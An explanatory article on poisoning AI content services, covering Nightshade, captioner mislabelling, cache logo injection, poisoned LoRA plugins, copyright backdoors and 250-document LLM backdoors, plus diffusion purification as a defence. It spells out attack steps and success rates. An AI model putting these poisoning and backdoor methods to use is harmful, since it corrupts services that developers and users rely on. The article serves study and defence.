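# Data poisoning of AI content services and diffusion-based defences against it

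## What is an AI content service, and where can bad data enter it?

An AI content service uses AI models to generate, edit or fetch text, images or other media for its users. Well-known examples are ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, both released to the public in 2022. Many papers call the output of such services AIGC, for AI-generated content. Developers train the models behind these services on text and pictures from the web, operators add databases and caches, and users supply their own prompts and images. Data poisoning means tampering with data that a system learns from or draws on, so that its output is wrong or serves the attacker.

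Some defences use diffusion models, the generative models behind many image generators. Developers train these models to remove noise from data step by step. In diffusion purification, a defender adds a chosen amount of noise to a suspect image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, hoping that this also removes any small hidden alteration. How much this helps depends on where the bad data entered the service and what the attacker was trying to achieve.

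### One request, from training data to delivery

When a user asks an image service for an oil painting of a dog on a beach, much of what determines the picture happened months earlier. Developers usually collect data, pre-process it, train a model, fine-tune it for particular needs and then release it, according to a survey of AI-generated content by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023).

**Collection.** An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. Developers crawl much of this material from public websites, so almost anyone can add to it. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023; last revised January 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, says an attacker can publish new pages, hack existing ones, trick someone out of a password or redirect the traffic during a download. Buying web domains is a cheaper route. Dataset publishers often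 release a list of web addresses instead of the files themselves, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Publishers can counter this by releasing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of every file. The hash shows whether a picture has been swapped since the publisher listed it, but not whether it was already bad.

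Bad data can also enter through the captions. Many developers use a second model to rewrite captions and improve them, so an attacker who tampers with that model can corrupt the image-caption pairs without changing any images. If enough pictures of cats are captioned "dog", a model asked to paint a dog on a beach may paint a cat instead.

**Training and fine-tuning.** Few outsiders can access a developer's training run, but many developers start from weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) downloaded from public repositories. Someone may have altered those weights, or retrained the model on harmful data and shared it again. NIST cites research in which hidden behaviours survived the next developer's fine-tuning. Text-to-image models can also be customised with plugins, and *Customization under Fire* (2026) examines the poisoning of these plugins. Where a service tunes its model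 on users' ratings, a group can steer later output by submitting false ratings in bulk.

Some services look up documents or reference images in a knowledge base and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add an item to the knowledge base can influence the outputs that use that item.

A cache can be even more exposed. Generating an image takes many denoising steps, and an operator may keep half-finished images from earlier requests so that later requests can skip some of them. Sun, Jie and Liu (2025) explain the mechanism in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The service converts each new prompt into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for stored prompts. If one is similar enough, the service resumes from that prompt's half-finished image and skips up to half of the steps. Otherwise, it generates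 the picture from scratch and, in Adobe's system NIRVANA, stores the half-finished images for later users, so an ordinary prompt is enough to write to the cache.

The layout of an image forms early in the process, so a logo in the stored state tends to carry over into the next customer's picture. Sun and colleagues built their own copy of NIRVANA, prepared 50 poisoned prompts for each of six logos, and replayed one million real user prompts. With the image model FLUX, 3,646 requests hit a poisoned entry and 2,104 of the resulting pictures showed the logo. With Stable Diffusion 3, 4,931 requests hit a poisoned entry, but only 1,360 pictures showed the logo. They attribute this to Stable Diffusion 3 being the weaker model, which often fails to draw a logo even when the prompt asks for one.

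**The prompt and the uploaded image.** The user types the prompt, but many services have a language model rewrite it with more detail before it reaches the generator. Alt and colleagues describe a manipulated rewriter that inserts a brand name into every prompt, so the dog on the beach might wear a branded collar. A user who asks the service to edit a picture found online also uploads anything a stranger has embedded in it. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) studies how hints embedded in an image can inject branding during editing.

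**Delivery.** The service may filter the finished image before storing it and sending it out. The filter is often a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, and classifiers can also be attacked. A service that fetches stored pictures may deliver a corrupted one, so anyone with write access to the storage is a risk at this stage too. When users post their pictures online, the next crawl can collect them.

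### Four attacks with overlapping names

Papers on content services use several attack names loosely. The differences lie in what the attacker changes and when.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data that the system learns from or draws on | Before the victim's request | Cats with the caption "dog" enter a training set, and prompts for dogs yield cats |
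| Adversarial example | One input; the trained model stays as it was | At the request | Black and white stickers make a classifier misread a road sign |
| Backdoor | The model, often through poisoned training data, and later an input that carries the trigger | Before and at the request | Training images with a small patch carry a false label; later, any image with the patch gets that label |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model processes as instructions | At the request | White text on a white web page tells a chatbot to ask readers for their email address |

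A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model, together with the trigger (a word, pattern or meaning) that sets it off. An attacker can create one by poisoning data or by editing the model's weights directly. The patch in the table comes from BadNets (2017), which NIST describes as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

The difference between poisoning and adversarial examples matters to a defender who wants to clean images. Both can use a perturbation, a small change to an image's pixel values that people usually cannot see. Removing the perturbation from an input is enough to stop an adversarial example, but a model that has already trained on poisoned images keeps what it learned, even if later inputs are clean. The hardest poison to spot by eye is the clean-label kind, a training example that looks correctly labelled to a person but contains a harmful perturbation. Nightshade, a 2024 attack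 on text-to-image models, uses such images.

The term "prompt injection" causes the most confusion. In *A Survey on ChatGPT*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe it as placing malicious prompts in the model's input, but they explain that input as the training dataset, which would make prompt injection a form of poisoning. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI-Generative Content for Intelligent Network Service*, equate it with jailbreaking. Alt and colleagues use "jailbreak" for an attack that defeats safeguards developers trained into the model, and "prompt injection" for one that defeats safeguards that exist only as written instructions. Their usage seems better because the two weaknesses need different fixes.

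Poisoning and prompt injection overlap at the knowledge base, though, because a planted document can contain a falsehood, which is poisoning, or a command, which is an indirect prompt injection. NIST reserves "poisoning" for the training stage, whereas Alt and colleagues extend it to the knowledge base and Sun and colleagues to the cache. The broader sense suits a running service because much of the data that shapes its output arrives after training.

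### What the attacker wants, knows and can spend

Attackers differ first in their goals. Some want to degrade a model's overall performance. In 2008 researchers poisoned a spam filter with spam emails full of words from legitimate messages, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. NIST notes that operators can usually detect such an attack because the model's usual performance figures drop. An attack that changes one concept, such as what the generator draws for "dog", leaves most of those figures unchanged. An attack that plants a trigger may not show up in testing unless the tester happens to use that trigger.

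An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model's training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker can only send queries and look at the results, as any customer can. Many cases fall between the two. An attacker who doesn't know the real model can still build an attack on a substitute and transfer it, so secrecy protects a service less than one might expect. NIST counts knowledge of the defences as part of the white-box setting. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat.

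The budget has two main parts, the number of items the attacker can corrupt and the size of the change to each. Vassilev, in a slide presentation for NIST, states that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can induce failures, which is ten items in a million. This figure is only an order of magnitude, since the number depends heavily on the goal. Flipping labels to ruin a whole model may take a large percentage of the training set, and clean-label backdoors typically need more examples than backdoors with false labels. The budget can also include queries. Before planting a logo, the cache attackers had to steal whichever cached prompts their probes happened to hit, and the median theft took 4,385 probes.

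### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the total size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value.

Suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightness values 120, 64, 200 and 33, on a scale from 0 to 255. One attacker changes every pixel by 8, giving 128, 56, 208 and 25. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 8, and its ℓ2 size is √(8² + 8² + 8² + 8²) = √256 = 16. A second attacker changes only the first pixel, from 120 to 136. ℓ∞ is now 16, twice as large, but ℓ2 is still √(16²) = 16. A limit on ℓ2 therefore allows a few large changes or many small ones, while a limit on ℓ∞ keeps the change to every pixel small.

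Papers often divide pixel values by 255, so a change of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, which is a common ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 figure is hard to interpret without the image size. If an attacker moves every value by 8/255, the ℓ2 norm is about 1.7 for a 32 by 32 colour image and about 12.2 for a 224 by 224 one, although the change looks much the same.

Neither norm measures what people notice. A bright sticker in one corner of an image is large by both norms, but a viewer may take it for part of the scene. This is one reason defences against faint perturbations may not work against visible triggers.

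### The noising formula

A diffusion model involves a fixed process that adds noise and a learned process that removes it. The first has a simple formula:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x is the original image, usually with its pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and x_t is the noisy image at timestep t, with a higher t meaning more noise. ε is random noise, drawn separately for each pixel value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") controls how much image and noise x_t contains. Developers fix its values in advance, and it falls from near 1, when the image is almost intact, to near 0, when almost only noise remains.

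The pixel with brightness 200 has a rescaled value of about 0.57. At a timestep where ᾱ_t is 0.9, the formula multiplies this value by √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and adds √0.1 ≈ 0.32 times the noise. If the random noise value is 0.5, the result is about 0.70, or a brightness of 216. Late in the process, where ᾱ_t is 0.1, the two weights are reversed, so the noise outweighs the picture.

Defenders state the noise level of purification either as the timestep at which they stop, t*, or as a standard deviation σ. Dividing the formula by √ᾱ_t connects the two: the noisy image equals the original plus noise of size σ = √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t), up to a change of scale. With ᾱ_t at 0.9, σ is one third. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 amounts to about 0.06 on the same −1 to 1 scale, roughly a fifth of that noise, and purification relies on this imbalance. (Authors who keep pixel values between 0 and 1 would write the same noise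 as one sixth, so σ values from different papers are not always comparable.)

For the reverse process, developers add known noise ε to a clean image at a random timestep t, then train a neural network to predict ε from the noisy image x_t and t by reducing the squared difference between the prediction and ε. To generate a picture, the service starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise. The models that Sun and colleagues tested took 30 such steps, with the prompt guiding each prediction. Starting instead from a noisy version of an existing image produces a cleaned image. It will not match the original exactly, because the network replaces lost detail with detail that its training images make likely.

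### Scoring attacks and defences

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on untouched inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on attacked inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, but only 600 after an attacker has perturbed them. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. The robust accuracy holds only for the attack tested, and a weak attack makes any defence look better than it is.

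Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted every image to be labelled "ostrich", and the system mislabels 400 of 1,000 images but calls only 250 of those ostriches, the error rate is 40% and the attack success rate is 25%. The choice of denominator can make an even bigger difference. In the cache experiment with FLUX, 58% of the requests that hit a poisoned entry produced a visible logo, but logos appeared for no more than about 0.2% of all the prompts that Sun and colleagues replayed.

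Surveys of content-service security often list poisoning as a threat. Wang and colleagues place poisoned samples and backdoors at the training stage, and add that attackers can use content models to mass-produce the poison. Li and colleagues name poisoning, flaws in the underlying software, and prompt injection as three attack vectors. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious users can add interference signals to a model's input. These surveys list what could go wrong, and the one experiment Li and colleagues run tests a detector for fake news, malicious code and unsafe reviews, so it provides little evidence about how often poisoning succeeds or what stops it.

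Most measurements of diffusion defences come from image classifiers. A typical example in NIST's guide combines a ready-made diffusion denoiser with a standard classifier to obtain a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that no perturbation below a stated ℓ2 size can change a given prediction. Classifiers are convenient to test because every test image has one right label. A generator asked for a dog on a beach has countless acceptable outputs, so testing the same defence on it requires another measure, such as the logo detector that Sun and colleagues ran on generated images.

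## How does poisoned training data change what a generator produces?

A text-to-image generator learns from captioned pictures which visual features go with each word. After training on many pictures of dogs with "dog" in the caption, it denoises towards fur and snouts when a prompt contains that word. Enough pictures of cats captioned "dog" can make it produce cats instead.

Large training sets offer less protection against poisoning than they once seemed to, because an attacker can target a single concept. Corrupting 1% of several hundred million pictures would take millions of poisoned ones, but someone who only wants to change what the model draws for "dog" competes with the dog pictures alone. If a set of 100 million pictures contained 50,000 of dogs, another 1,000 mislabelled pictures would make up only 0.001% of the set but about 2% of everything with the caption "dog". Nightshade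 examined LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used collection of web images, and found very little training data for each concept, even when captions with related words were counted. In a first test, 500 to 1,000 ordinary pictures with wrong captions were enough to corrupt a single concept.

### How Nightshade hides a cat in a picture of a dog

Researchers call pictures with wrong captions dirty-label poison. They are fairly easy to filter out, since a model that compares images with text can spot a cat with the caption "dog". Nightshade avoids this by using pictures that match their captions. The attacker proceeds as follows:

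1. Choose a target concept, such as "dog", and a second concept for the model to draw instead, such as "cat".
2. Collect real pictures of dogs with captions that clearly describe dogs.
3. Have an image generator produce typical pictures of cats, to serve as references.
4. Perturb each dog picture until its features resemble those of a reference cat, while keeping the change too faint to notice.
5. Post the pictures and captions where a crawler will find them.

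The perturbation works because generators such as Stable Diffusion don't learn from pixels directly. An encoder first compresses each picture into a much smaller set of numbers, and the model adds and removes noise there. The attacker searches for a perturbation δ that solves

minimise Dist(F(x + δ), F(x_ref)), with δ below a set size

where x is the dog picture, x_ref is the reference cat, F is the encoder and Dist is the distance between the two sets of numbers. A person who looks at x + δ sees a dog, but the denoiser trains on numbers that resemble a cat's, together with the caption "dog".

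The developers tested Nightshade on four generators, including Stable Diffusion 2 and its larger successor SDXL. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a prompt in SDXL, several times fewer than the wrong captions had required. This seems to be partly because the reference cats are all typical cats, so the poisoned pictures push the model in one consistent direction, whereas ordinary dog pictures vary in breed, pose and background.

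The attacker needs to know or approximate the encoder. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) expect clean-label poison made for one generator to have little effect on others (*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*). Their team overlaps with Nightshade's, so they are partly criticising their own work.

The damage also spreads beyond the target word. Poison aimed at "dog" affects related words such as "puppy", which Nightshade's developers call bleed-through. This spread suits their purpose, because they built the tool for artists who want to deter crawlers that ignore opt-out requests. It is a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) examines poisoned models that produce unsafe images from harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The attack also affected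 prompts it had not targeted, especially those for similar concepts, which made it easier to detect.

Attacks on many concepts at once can make a generator produce random, incoherent images for most prompts. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) gives a theoretical account of this collapse and confirms it in experiments.

### Buying a way into the training set

All of this assumes that the attacker's pictures reach the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that this can be inexpensive. They searched LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned web images, for suitable captions whose images were on domains they could buy for a total of $1,000 or less. They then swapped the images in their own copy of the data, leaving the live web unchanged, and used that copy to train OpenCLIP,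 an open model that scores how well an image and a text match.

One experiment tried to make the model misclassify a chosen picture, and succeeded in 60% of cases with 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The other tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe. The experiments showed that an attacker with no control over the captions could still find useful ones and buy the images paired with them, though neither experiment poisoned a generator itself.

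Since then, developers have changed how they caption images more than how they collect them. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 text-to-image models released up to October 2024 and found no information on training data or captions for three of them. Nine of the other ten used images from the internet, and every documented model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used a vision-language model to write captions. Except for OpenAI and Google, the developers of these newer models used publicly available captioners.

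An attacker who buys a domain can therefore still supply a picture, but a captioner may replace its caption. If the attacker supplies a picture of a cat captioned "dog", the captioner will change the caption to "cat". Recaptioning doesn't stop Nightshade's pictures, because the captioner identifies a dog in them and writes "dog", as the attacker wants.

### Turning the captioner against the generator

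Wu and colleagues' attack, adversarial mislabelling, makes the captioner write the false label. The attacker takes an unaltered picture, for example of a statue, and perturbs it until its features inside the captioner resemble those of a cat picture. The formula is the same as for Nightshade, but F is now the captioner's image encoder. The captioner describes the statue as a cat, the developer trains the generator on the picture with that description, and the generator later draws statues when users ask for cats. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) classes attacks through the captioner as an indirect route, separate from dirty-label and clean-label poisoning.

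The attack succeeded against all three open captioners in the study, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. Wu and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ change of up to 16/255, twice the common limit of 8/255. They counted a success only if the caption named the false concept, left out the true one and matched the false picture better than the true picture. The attack succeeded on 71% to 73% of images from LAION-Aesthetic and 89% to 93% of those from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed photographs. Plain backgrounds, which are more common in LAION-Aesthetic, probably leave less room to hide a perturbation.

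Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 image-caption pairs, with poison for 25 concepts. A second model checked each output, and the attack counted as successful if the requested concept was missing. An unpoisoned model fails this check 9% of the time.

| Poisoned images per concept | Outputs without the requested concept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 100 | 89% |
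| 125 | 95% |

The same images worked on SDXL (94%) and on FLUX (99%), which has a different architecture. This is an advantage over Nightshade, because the false captions affect any generator that trains on them. The perturbed images were also usually more effective than ordinary pictures with wrong captions, which reached 85% on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

These doses are large, though. The 125 poisoned images for each of 25 concepts made up a quarter of the fine-tuning set. Wu and colleagues also trained the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisoned images per concept, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Poisoned images still made up 2.5% of that data, compared with 0.00025% in the domain-buying experiment. These results give little evidence of how a few hundred poisoned images would affect a model trained on a crawl of hundreds of millions, where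 each concept also has many more clean examples.

The basic attack fails more than 99% of the time when attackers don't have access to the captioner's weights. To make it transfer to such captioners, Wu and colleagues optimised each perturbation against eight public image encoders. Of the resulting images, 42% fooled Microsoft's commercial captioner and 45% fooled Google's. The "over 73%" in the paper's abstract refers to a later step, in which they fine-tuned a generator on only the images that had fooled the commercial captioner. The generator then failed on 82% of outputs with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. Selecting images this way is realistic because anyone can test them before posting, and 1,000 captions cost only $0.60 or $1.50. Microsoft acknowledged the report but judged that it had no security impact.

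An attacker may be able to use the same perturbation on every picture. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) presents a universal attack that changes 7 of the 577 patches into which a captioner divides an image. The attack forced a caption of the attacker's choice in 94% to 96% of cases. Parekh studied offensive captions and content moderation, so the attack's effect on a generator's training is an open question.

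Wu and colleagues also tried several defences:

- **JPEG compression before captioning** stopped the basic attack completely. When the attacker included an approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, 89% of images fooled the captioner again.
- **A filter that removes pairs with a poor match between image and caption** caught every poisoned pair while discarding 5% of the clean ones. The same adaptive attack also pushed up the match score, and the filter then caught only 6%.
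- **Three captioners for each image, with a random choice among their captions,** cut mislabelling to 38%, but the generator still failed on 60% of outputs. When the system always chose the best-matching caption, mislabelling rose to 99%, because the attacker had optimised for exactly that score.

Diffusion purification was the most effective defence against the adaptive attacker. When Wu and colleagues ran DiffPure, a standard version of it, on the attacker's images, only 1.7% still fooled the captioner. However, the attacker had prepared for JPEG and the matching filter but not for DiffPure, so a better-informed one might do better. Purification also blurred the images given to the captioner. The average match between captions and original pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the training pairs dropped below 0.2, a common cut-off for discarding data. Purifying 50,000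 images on one graphics card took over 26 days, or about 45 seconds per image.

### Backdoors planted through data alone

A mislabelling attack changes what the model draws for an ordinary word, so any user might notice it, while a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor by adding pictures to a fine-tuning set, with no control over the training. They imagine a copyright owner who wants to sue the developer of a generator. The attack aims to make the model reproduce the owner's picture in response to a particular prompt, even though it never trained on that picture, to give the owner evidence for court.

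SilentBadDiffusion spreads the elements of a protected picture across many harmless ones. Suppose the protected picture shows a red dragon with a silver helmet on a broken tower. A multimodal language model lists the main elements and describes each with a phrase, and a segmentation model cuts them out. A language model then writes new captions that contain these phrases. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of an image, paints a new scene around each element, so the helmet may end up on a museum shelf. A copy detector scores how closely each result resembles the original, and the attacker remakes any that are too close.

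Each poisoned picture has an accurate caption, and none is a copy or contains a pixel perturbation. The trigger is a prompt that combines all the phrases, which makes the generator put the elements back together.

Wang and colleagues counted an output as infringing if the copy detector gave it a similarity above 0.5. This is a technical threshold, and a court could judge infringement differently. They attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 protected pictures from the image service Midjourney. When poison made up 5% of a small fine-tuning set, 17% of the outputs from the trigger prompt counted as infringing, and at 15% poison this rose to 55%. They then kept the poison at an average of 118 pictures and added more clean data.

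| Clean pictures | Infringing outputs | Share of poison |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 15.7% | 1.2% |
| 30,000 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| 60,000 | 1.1% | 0.2% |

At the 0.20% ratio highlighted in the paper's abstract, only about one output in 100 infringed. That may be enough for this attacker, who can run the prompt hundreds of times and needs only one good copy, but it would be of little use to someone who wanted the trigger to work reliably. With six poisoned pictures among 10,000 clean ones, the attack failed entirely.

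The title's claim about stronger models rests on tests of Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.5. At 10% poison, the share of infringing outputs rose from 18% with version 1.1 to 48% with version 1.4, then fell to 45% with version 1.5. The claim is plausible because a model that is better at combining elements in one picture should also be better at reassembling a copyrighted image from its parts. But five closely related versions of one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

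Earlier backdoor attacks such as BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, both from 2023, demand much more of the attacker, who must change the training process itself. For selected examples, the attacker adds a fixed pattern to the noise and trains the network to turn noise with that pattern into a chosen image. TrojDiff can also target a whole category of images. Anyone who later supplies starting noise with the pattern gets the attacker's output. Someone who can only post pictures online cannot do this, because the developer's own software draws the noise during training. These attacks are therefore mainly a danger when the attacker trains a model and passes it on to others.

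### Poisoned plugins and shared models

Users of image generators often share models, and many share LoRA plugins, small files that add a new style or character to a base model. A LoRA leaves a weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and adds αBA to it, where B and A are much smaller matrices and α sets the strength. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, a plugin of rank 8 stores two matrices of 8,000 numbers each, or 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Plugins therefore take little compute to train and are easy to download and combine.

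*Customization under Fire* describes how an attacker can exploit this with PoisonLoRA. The attacker picks a popular paid plugin and releases a free version that looks just as good but contains a hidden function. In "concept hijacking", general words bring up the attacker's content, such as a politician's face in pictures of heroes. "Task injection" lets the plugin produce illegal or pornographic images, but only with a secret key.

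The researchers report close to 100% success on the sharing platforms Civitai and Liblib, with almost no accidental activations. Neither platform detected the poisoned plugins. Both check preview images and descriptions but lack tools to inspect the weights. The hidden functions also survived more than five rounds of merging with other models, so a user who combines plugins and uploads the result can unknowingly spread the poison. The tests show that the attack is feasible but don't measure how many poisoned plugins are in circulation.

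A complete model can pick up several backdoors as successive people fine-tune and republish it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Awakening the Hydra* that each backdoor ties words to new images within the same set of weights. When these ties conflict, older backdoors stop working and image quality falls. Poisoning many concepts can cause the same collapse. The paper's method, Hydra, searches for rare trigger words that interfere with each other as little as possible, and adds training examples that preserve the model's output for normal prompts. With eight attackers and 500 pairs of concepts, it reached a success rate of about 95%. However, Hydra's attackers fine-tune the model themselves, so this result does not carry over to people who can only add data.

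### How many documents does it take to poison a text generator?

Text generators learn from documents instead of captioned pictures, and researchers have studied more systematically how much poisoned data it takes to affect them. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project that involved Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally received more text, about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter.

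The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, continued with the trigger phrase and ended with 400 to 900 random tokens.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect using perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the score by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's (420,000 out of 260 billion). The largest model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this made no clear difference, perhaps because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which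 would offset the dilution.

Two further experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more to an attack's success than their share of the data. In one, the team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers had only three cases and drew no general rule from them.

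The result is evidence that a bigger training set isn't automatically safer, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can make a current commercial chatbot do whatever an attacker wants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is a much simpler goal than one such as stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. The models trained from scratch also had no later training as assistants, and such training might weaken a backdoor or bring it out.

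*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether poisoned pretraining data can make small models that write computer commands insert an attacker's payload after a trigger. With one type of poison, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, did so in only 1.1% of cases after pretraining, but in 16.2% after fine-tuning on instructions and 12.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The smallest model, at 600 million parameters, never exceeded 3.4%. Models trained without poison never inserted the payload. A harmful action thus seems harder to plant than gibberish, but later training does not necessarily remove it and can make it easier to trigger.

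It is also unclear whether the near-constant number applies to images. In the copyright experiment by Wang, Shen and colleagues, infringing outputs fell from 25% to 1% when the clean data grew twelvefold and the number of poisoned pictures stayed the same. Among many other differences between the two studies, the one that found the near-constant number planted a crude response to a fixed phrase, while the copyright attack needed the model to memorise about five visual elements and combine them correctly. A generator's developer should therefore not rely on dilution for protection, and an attacker cannot assume that 250 pictures will be enough.

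### Poisoning without an attacker

Generators can also degrade when their own pictures end up in their training data. Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, had Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate 900 faces, retrained it on them, generated 900 new faces and repeated this for five rounds. Quality improved slightly in the first round and then fell, and by the fifth round the faces were badly distorted. This happened even when only 3.3% of each training set was generated and the rest were real photographs, whereas a model retrained only on real photographs remained stable. Neither matching the colours to real pictures nor replacing poor images prevented the collapse, and the damage extended to prompts unrelated to the faces. Five more rounds of training on real photographs only partly repaired a model that had been trained on 25% generated faces. The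 experiment repeatedly used a small set of similar pictures, so it probably exaggerates the effect of training on a varied web crawl, but it shows that images can harm a generator even when their captions are correct and nobody has tampered with them.

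## How does adding and removing noise clean a poisoned image?

Diffusion purification stopped nearly all of the perturbed pictures in Wu and colleagues' captioning experiment. They used DiffPure, which *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. Earlier purifiers relied on other kinds of generative model, which tended to produce poorer or less varied images. A defender can place DiffPure in front of an existing classifier without changing the classifier or knowing what the attack is.

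### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure measures time on a continuous scale from 0, the untouched image, to 1, almost pure noise. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a noise level t*. Nie and colleagues mostly used about 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.15 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.
2. Add noise to the suspect image in one go, using the noising formula with t set to t*.
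3. Run the reverse process of a ready-made diffusion model from t* back to 0. Each step covers 0.001 of the time scale, so a t* of 0.1 takes 100 steps.
4. Pass the result to the classifier.

At each reverse step, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable given the training pictures. The score equals the predicted noise, rescaled and with its sign reversed. The process moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise, so two runs on the same image give different results.

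In a basic test on CIFAR-10, attacks on the classifier alone, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, reduced its accuracy to 0%. With DiffPure in front, the classifier labelled about 90% of the same attacked images correctly. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the figure was 67%. Purification also lowers accuracy on clean images. DiffPure's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89%, whereas *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) reports about 95% for the same classifier architecture without a purifier. Attacks that take the purifier into account are considerably more effective than these basic ones.

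### What the theory guarantees

Nie and colleagues prove two theorems. One concerns the distribution of clean images, p, and that of attacked images, q. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. If p_t and q_t are the distributions after the process has added noise up to time t, then

d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

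with equality only when the two are already the same. In other words, clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as noise increases. The proof shows that the divergence shrinks at a rate of half the current noise rate times another measure of difference, the Fisher divergence, which is never negative.

This result applies to any two distributions that are smooth enough, so photographs of cats and photographs of dogs also grow closer as noise increases. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its original class, as Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD*.

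The other theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can drift from the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + σ · C₁ + γ · C₂

where δ is the perturbation and distances are ℓ2 norms. σ is the noise level as a standard deviation, and γ is another quantity that grows with t*. C₁ depends on the number of pixel values and the required confidence, and C₂ on the largest score the network can produce. More noise therefore allows more drift.

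The bound never falls below ‖δ‖, the size of the original perturbation, so it cannot show that purification removes any of the perturbation. It is also loose, because for CIFAR-10 with a t* of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the middle term alone is about 27.5, roughly eight times the largest perturbation that a limit of 8/255 allows.

### A worked example

DiffPure's noise rate rises linearly, β(t) = β_min + (β_max − β_min)t, and ᾱ, which sets the mix of image and noise, is e raised to minus the total of this rate up to t*. With the usual constants for this type of model, β_min = 0.1 and β_max = 20, the total at t* = 0.1 is 0.1 × 0.1 + 19.9 × 0.1² / 2 = 0.1095, which gives an ᾱ of about 0.896. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) also reports a value of about 0.90 for its CIFAR-10 model.

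This is almost the same mix as in the earlier example with ᾱ at 0.9. At any single pixel, the noise is typically about 0.32, more than five times as large as a perturbation of 8/255, which is about 0.059 after the formula has scaled it down.

The comparison is very different for the whole image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose someone knew the clean picture and the perturbation's pattern of pluses and minuses. They could subtract the picture, flip the sign wherever the pattern has a minus, and add everything up. The perturbation would contribute 3,072 × 0.059, or about 182. The noise values would partly cancel, leaving a random total with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.32, or about 18. The perturbation's contribution would therefore be about ten times the standard deviation of the noise total.

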